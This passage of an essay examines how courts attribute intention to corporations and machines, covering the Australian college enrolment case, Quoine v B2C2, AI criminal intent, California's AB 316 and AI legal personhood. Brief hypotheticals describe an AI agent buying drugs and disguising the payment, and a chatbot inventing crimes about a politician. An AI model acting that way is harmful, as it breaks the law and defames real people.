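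Two checks protected people whom an agent had misled or who couldn't do the course. A member of staff telephoned each applicant about two days after they applied, when the agent wouldn't be there. The college also withdrew students who didn't log on and whom it couldn't reach in the first weeks. About half of those who enrolled left before the date, largely because of the second check. Then enrolments fell, and the agents complained that the process was too difficult. On 7 September 2015 the college replaced its telephone call with one that the agent started and stayed for, and stopped withdrawing students it couldn't reach.

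Monthly revenue rose from about $326,000 in August to $18.9 million in December. Around 6,000 students enrolled after the change and passed the first date. Of these, 86.5% never opened the course website and 99.7% never finished the course.

The regulator accused the college of unconscionable conduct, which Australian consumer law forbids. The college replied that it had not intended its agents to misbehave and had, at worst, run an imperfect system. The High Court dismissed its appeal, and two of the seven judges, Justice Gordon and Justice Edelman, gave reasons directly relevant to corporate states of mind.

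Justice Gordon wrote that "Corporations 'think' and act through systems", and that a court could infer what the college intended from the way it had redesigned its enrolment process. Justice Edelman said that courts usually need to find a person whose intention counts as the company's, but can also attribute an intention to a company directly from its systems. The regulator therefore didn't have to show that any individual had chosen to enrol unsuitable students as a way of making money.

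Justice Edelman also explained that people intend both their ends and the means they choose, whether or not they like the means. Someone who boards a plane from London to Manchester to escape a pursuer intends to go to Manchester, even if it is the last place they want to be. Foreseeing a result, even with certainty, is only evidence of having chosen it. On this account, enrolling more unsuitable students was the college's means of increasing its profits, though it did not want such students for their own sake.

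One way to check such a claim is to ask whether the plan would have worked without the harm. If every student who had been misled or was unable to study had dropped out in time, much of the new revenue would have disappeared. By contrast, a road haulier may switch to a shorter route past a school, knowing that this makes an accident more likely. It saves just as much fuel if no child is ever hurt, so it may be reckless, but it doesn't intend accidents.

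Justice Gordon drew on the theory of "systems intentionality" developed by Elise Bant, an Australian legal scholar. Bant holds that a company's systems manifest its intentions in that they both reveal and embody them. The first sense resembles the evidential reading of interpretivism, and the second resembles the constitutive reading. Justice Gordon also noted that a pattern of behaviour may be a sequence of events from which one can predict later ones, which is nearly Dennett's reason for ascribing intentions. But courts using this approach also look beyond what outsiders can see. Justice Gordon listed staff testimony, bonus rules, scripts for handling complaints and the default settings of software as evidence, along with the pattern of harm to customers.

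Justice Edelman was more guarded about whether companies really have intentions. Although he cited List and Pettit's *Group Agency*, he called a corporation a "construct" and said that courts should treat its system "as though" it were a natural person. He drew a comparison with Australian rules football, in which a team can score a point when the other side knocks the ball through the posts, even though none of the team's own players has scored. Someone like Moen, who thinks that group agents are useful fictions, could accept all of this. The example shows that rules can credit a group with something that no member did, which French's account of corporate decisions already relied on, but it doesn't show that the team wanted anything.

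In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, Bant (2025) explains the theory with the example of a cook. Someone who follows a cake recipe means to bake a cake, which is clear without reading the cook's mind. This is true even if a machine beats the eggs or a hired helper adds the flour only to annoy someone. If the cook claims to be following a cake recipe but the steps produce pancakes, Bant would start by assuming that the cook meant to make pancakes. The cook can show otherwise, perhaps by proving that the food processor broke down. But that excuse stops being believable if the same thing happens repeatedly and the cook never changes anything.

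A cook who burns the cake every week doesn't want burnt cake. Some people are bad at baking, and some companies are badly run. An interpretivist can allow for this by asking what the cook would do if told that the oven was too hot. Bant instead presumes that a company knows the critical features of the systems it uses, and puts the burden of proving a mistake on the company. That is reasonable in a lawsuit, since the company has the documents, but a court may then find an intention where a neutral interpreter would find incompetence.

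The college's case didn't test this difference. A few weeks before the change, the college's corporate services manager had written to the chief executive stressing the importance of both checks. Managers had also seen an audit of a partner's online courses, which had no such withdrawals and where 85% of the students who incurred a debt had never logged in. With evidence like this, a court hardly needs a new theory to conclude that the college knew what it was doing, but a case without such evidence would be harder.

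Bant and Justice Edelman disagree about which systems count as a company's own. Edelman spoke of systems built with the authority of the senior people who control the company. Bant thinks this risks bringing back the identification doctrine, because a company could let a bad practice develop, reward staff for following it, and then point out that its directors had never heard of it. Bant would count a practice as the company's own if the company had in fact adopted it. This resembles Hess's view that a company's commitments can be found in its unwritten practices.

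It isn't yet clear how far Australian courts will take the theory. Bant reads two other judges as arguably endorsing Justice Gordon's analysis, but the case concerned a statute that expressly covers "a system of conduct". The judges inferred the college's state of mind from its enrolment process. In the same proceedings they also judged Blake Wills, a senior officer of the parent company who had chaired the meeting where the changes were agreed. To hold him liable as an accessory, they had to find that he personally knew the essential facts, though not that he knew they amounted to unconscionable conduct. They inferred his knowledge from what he had heard and done.

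### Selling at ten bitcoin

When a machine acts, a judge looking for a state of mind can turn to the people who built it. In April 2017, two customers of Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, bought the digital currency ether at about 250 times its market price. No person had decided on the trades. Quoine had changed some passwords and forgotten to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges, so its books soon held very few orders. Its software then calculated that the two customers, who had borrowed ether, might not be able to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

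The best available price came from another program, which belonged to the trading firm B2C2. The program's designer, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback of 10 bitcoin per ether so that it would have a price to use when the market was empty. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine relied on the law of mistake, under which a contract can fail if one side knew that the other was mistaken about its terms. To apply this, judges had to say what B2C2 knew at the moment when its computer made a sale in the middle of the night. In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the majority answered that they should look at the programmer. They reasoned that the program was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input, and so could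 do only what Boonen had programmed it to do. The test was whether, at any time from writing the program to the trades themselves, he knew or should have known that only someone acting by mistake would ever accept such an offer, and meant to take advantage of it. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to protect his firm against unexpected events, so B2C2 won. (The majority also held that the buyers were mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the contract, so the argument from mistake might have failed anyway.)

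*What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?*, an article from SCL, a society for technology lawyers, quotes the trial judge's view that trading programs have "no mind of their own" and are no different from a blender that saves a cook some work. The judge had noted a remark by Lord Briggs, a British judge, that courts know how to find the governing mind of a corporation and would no doubt be able to do the same for robots, which would extend the identification doctrine to software.

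The test worked in this case because Boonen had typed in the number ten, and determinism had little to do with it. A deterministic chess program can play moves that its programmer never imagined and couldn't have found. If an AI system bargains over a price in ordinary language, the people who trained it may never have thought about that kind of sale, even if the system always gives the same reply to the same message. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law on Unilateral Mistakes in Singapore* asks whose mental state should count when an AI system without fixed responses makes the contract with no human involved at the time. The same question arises for deterministic systems once they are complicated enough.

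Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought the majority had asked the wrong question even about Boonen. No programmer can foresee a particular mistake months in advance, so a test based on what the programmer foresaw would nearly always protect the firm that uses the program. Mance would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought if he had known what was happening on the exchange that night. Such a trader would obviously have thought something had gone wrong, since B2C2 itself emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and he saw no reason to think that people who use them agree to be bound by whatever a malfunction produces.

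Mance's approach doesn't require the machine to have a mind or the programmer to have foresight, so it would work just as well for an AI system whose designers had no idea what it would offer. Its weakness is that it gives traders less certainty. The majority pointed out that the parties had chosen to trade through programs that would conclude deals without anyone reviewing them, and had not bargained for a right to reconsider those deals afterwards. Letting a trader undo a sale because it later looks absurd would give that trader a right the others didn't agree to.

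Under Bant's method, the court would look at B2C2's system as a whole. Bant regards automated tools as parts of a company's way of acting, not as agents, and thinks that default settings reveal a great deal about what the company prefers. The fallback price was a default setting, and it shows that B2C2 was prepared to sell at 10 bitcoin when the market was empty. It is less clear whether it also shows a plan to profit from other people's errors, because a program that needs some number to keep running would have a fallback price with or without such a plan. To find out why the number was ten, the court would probably have to ask Boonen.

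### Criminal intent and the intentional stance

None of these judges took the intentional stance towards a machine. Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor considered doing so for criminal law in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law* (2020). They took the elements a prosecutor has to prove one at a time, asking whether an AI system could carry out the forbidden act, have the required state of mind, and have the mental capacities that make someone responsible. The intentional stance helps with the state of mind. If the best explanation of what a program did is that it wanted certain goods and believed that a certain seller had them, one can say that it meant to buy them.

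In 2014 a group of artists set up the Random Darknet Shopper, a program that spent a small weekly sum in bitcoin on a hidden online market. It chose its purchases at random and had them sent to a gallery in Switzerland, and one delivery contained ecstasy pills. The police seized the exhibits and eventually let the matter drop. It is hard to attribute criminal intent to the program, because we can predict its behaviour as well by assuming it picks items at random as by assuming it has a goal. The case for intent would be much stronger if somebody had told an AI agent to find ecstasy and the agent had tried several sellers and disguised the payment. Even then, a court would have established only that the agent intended to buy drugs. Before anyone could sensibly punish the agent instead of its owner, the court would also have to determine whether the agent could understand why it shouldn't buy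 them.

Prosecutors would also need some way of proving such an intention. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, offers measures called agency and intention quotient, meant to help determine responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm. Suppose a self-driving car has hit a pedestrian. An investigator estimates how likely the collision was, given how the car drives, and how likely it would have been under the safest and the most dangerous ways of driving open to it. The difference between the two extremes is the car's agency over the outcome, and the quotient says where the car fell between them:

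intention quotient = (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

If the safest driving gave a 5% chance of a collision, the most dangerous 85%, and the car's own driving 25%, then its agency was 0.8 and its quotient was 0.25. The car had a lot of influence over the outcome and behaved more like a careful driver than like one trying to hit somebody. If black ice had narrowed the range to between 80% and 85%, the agency would have been 0.05 and the quotient would have meant very little. One case is weak evidence, so the method also examines the car's behaviour in generated variations of what happened.

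But a high quotient doesn't prove intention in Justice Edelman's sense. A car that is in a great hurry and indifferent to pedestrians may drive almost as dangerously as one that is trying to hit them. The investigator could tell the two apart by moving the pedestrian to a different street, because only the car trying to hit the pedestrian would change its route.

The American legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin think it is mostly unnecessary to look for intentions in machines. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they argue that present AI programs lack human-like intentions, so people who use them might escape legal rules that require intention. They propose that courts apply objective standards instead. A court might presume that a program intends the reasonably foreseeable results of its actions, or ask whether the people who built and used it took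 reasonable care to reduce the risk.

In a defamation suit over a false story, an American politician must usually prove that the publisher knew the story was false or was reckless about whether it was true. If a chatbot falsely says the politician was convicted of bribery, perhaps nobody at the company knew that the story existed, and the chatbot may not be capable of knowing anything. Under an objective standard, the politician could instead argue that the company had not done enough to stop its chatbot from inventing crimes.

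This is similar to the Law Commission's argument about corporate negligence and has the same advantage, that a court can apply it without a theory of mind. But a court that presumes intention whenever harm was foreseeable will treat the hurried car and the hunting car alike, although the law often punishes deliberate harm more severely than careless harm and people want to know which they have suffered. Engineers can sometimes tell the two cars apart, so there is a case for letting courts do so too, at least when deciding how heavily to penalise the company that put the car on the road.

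### Liability and intention come apart

A proven intention may not lead to liability. B2C2 intended its program to sell ether at 10 bitcoin in an empty market, but this was lawful, so the intention did not make it liable to the buyers. Anyone can recognise the intention of a nine-year-old who burns down a barn on purpose, but no English court can convict a child under ten of a crime.

Liability can also arise where the thing that did the harm has no mind, as when strict liability makes a manufacturer pay for a burn from a defective kettle. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays when a delivery driver carelessly runs somebody over in the course of work. Bant separates vicarious liability from the cases about a company's own state of mind. The employer is liable for the driver's wrong, whereas a court that finds an intention in the college's enrolment process holds the college liable for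 its own conduct.

Vicarious liability for careless driving does not require a finding about what the driver was thinking, because courts judge carelessness by comparing the driver with a reasonable driver. A court could make the same comparison for a self-driving van. It would only have to accept that a machine's driving can fall below that standard.

Under AB 316, a law California passed in 2025, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If a hospital's AI system orders the wrong dose of a drug and the patient sues, the hospital can't answer that the system made its own decision. It can still argue that the dose didn't cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen the error, or that someone else was partly at fault.

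AB 316 doesn't make anyone strictly liable, and the patient must still prove whatever the claim ordinarily requires. If the error was unforeseeable and everyone took reasonable care, the patient may get nothing. List's licensing proposal would prevent this by requiring somebody to accept liability in advance.

The law also doesn't deny that AI systems act autonomously, but it makes their autonomy irrelevant to the defence, so a court need not decide whether the hospital's system was an agent. This fits Freire and colleagues' idea of an "agentic tool", a system that can pursue goals with some independence while people set its aims and limits, and that needn't have intentions or responsibilities of its own. A philosopher who regards the system as a full intentional agent could support the law too, since a driver's free will doesn't excuse an employer from paying for harm the driver carelessly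 causes.

### Whether a machine should be a legal person

Being predictable as an agent doesn't make something a legal person, since foxes are predictable in this way and aren't legal persons. Deserving blame doesn't make something a legal person either. In Salomon v Salomon (1897), the best-known case about companies, the House of Lords held that a London bootmaker's company was a separate person from him. Aron Salomon had sold his business to the company and held all but six of its 20,007 shares, and his family held the rest. The company had no mind of its own, and nobody could have explained what it did without mentioning what Salomon wanted. Its personhood still mattered a great deal to him, because when the company failed he didn't have to pay its other creditors.

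Whether to grant legal personhood to a machine is therefore mostly a question about what would happen if one did.

A good argument for limited AI personhood starts from this point and doesn't rely on machines having minds. In ancient Rome a slave could trade with a fund that the master had set aside, called a *peculium*. People who dealt with the slave could claim against the fund, and the master's other property was largely safe. The legal theorist Ugo Pagallo has suggested a digital version for robots. An AI system that makes contracts could have a registered fund of its own, and those who dealt with it would know in advance how much money stood behind it. A customer whom it cheated could claim on the fund without first finding out whether the fault lay with the developer, the firm that adapted the system or the shop that used it. Such a system would be a person for the purpose of owing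 money, with no right to vote, to marry or to stay switched on. (The comparison concerns only the fund. A Roman slave was a human being who was wronged by having no rights.)

In October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. Salomon's case gives this objection some force, since his company's personhood mainly protected him. A firm might give its AI system a very small fund of its own and let the system take large risks. When the money ran out, injured customers would have a claim only against a legal person with no assets, reputation or fear of prison.

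The defender of limited personhood can answer that the state could set a minimum size for the fund and keep the firm liable for its own carelessness, so that personhood would add a source of compensation without taking one away. But then it is hard to see what personhood contributes. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* observes that if AI systems are not legal persons, the companies that develop them will most likely hold the money for compensation, which is ordinary corporate responsibility. The firm could also buy insurance, or set up a separate company to own each system and hold its fund. Existing law already allows this, and the separate company would have directors whom a court could question.
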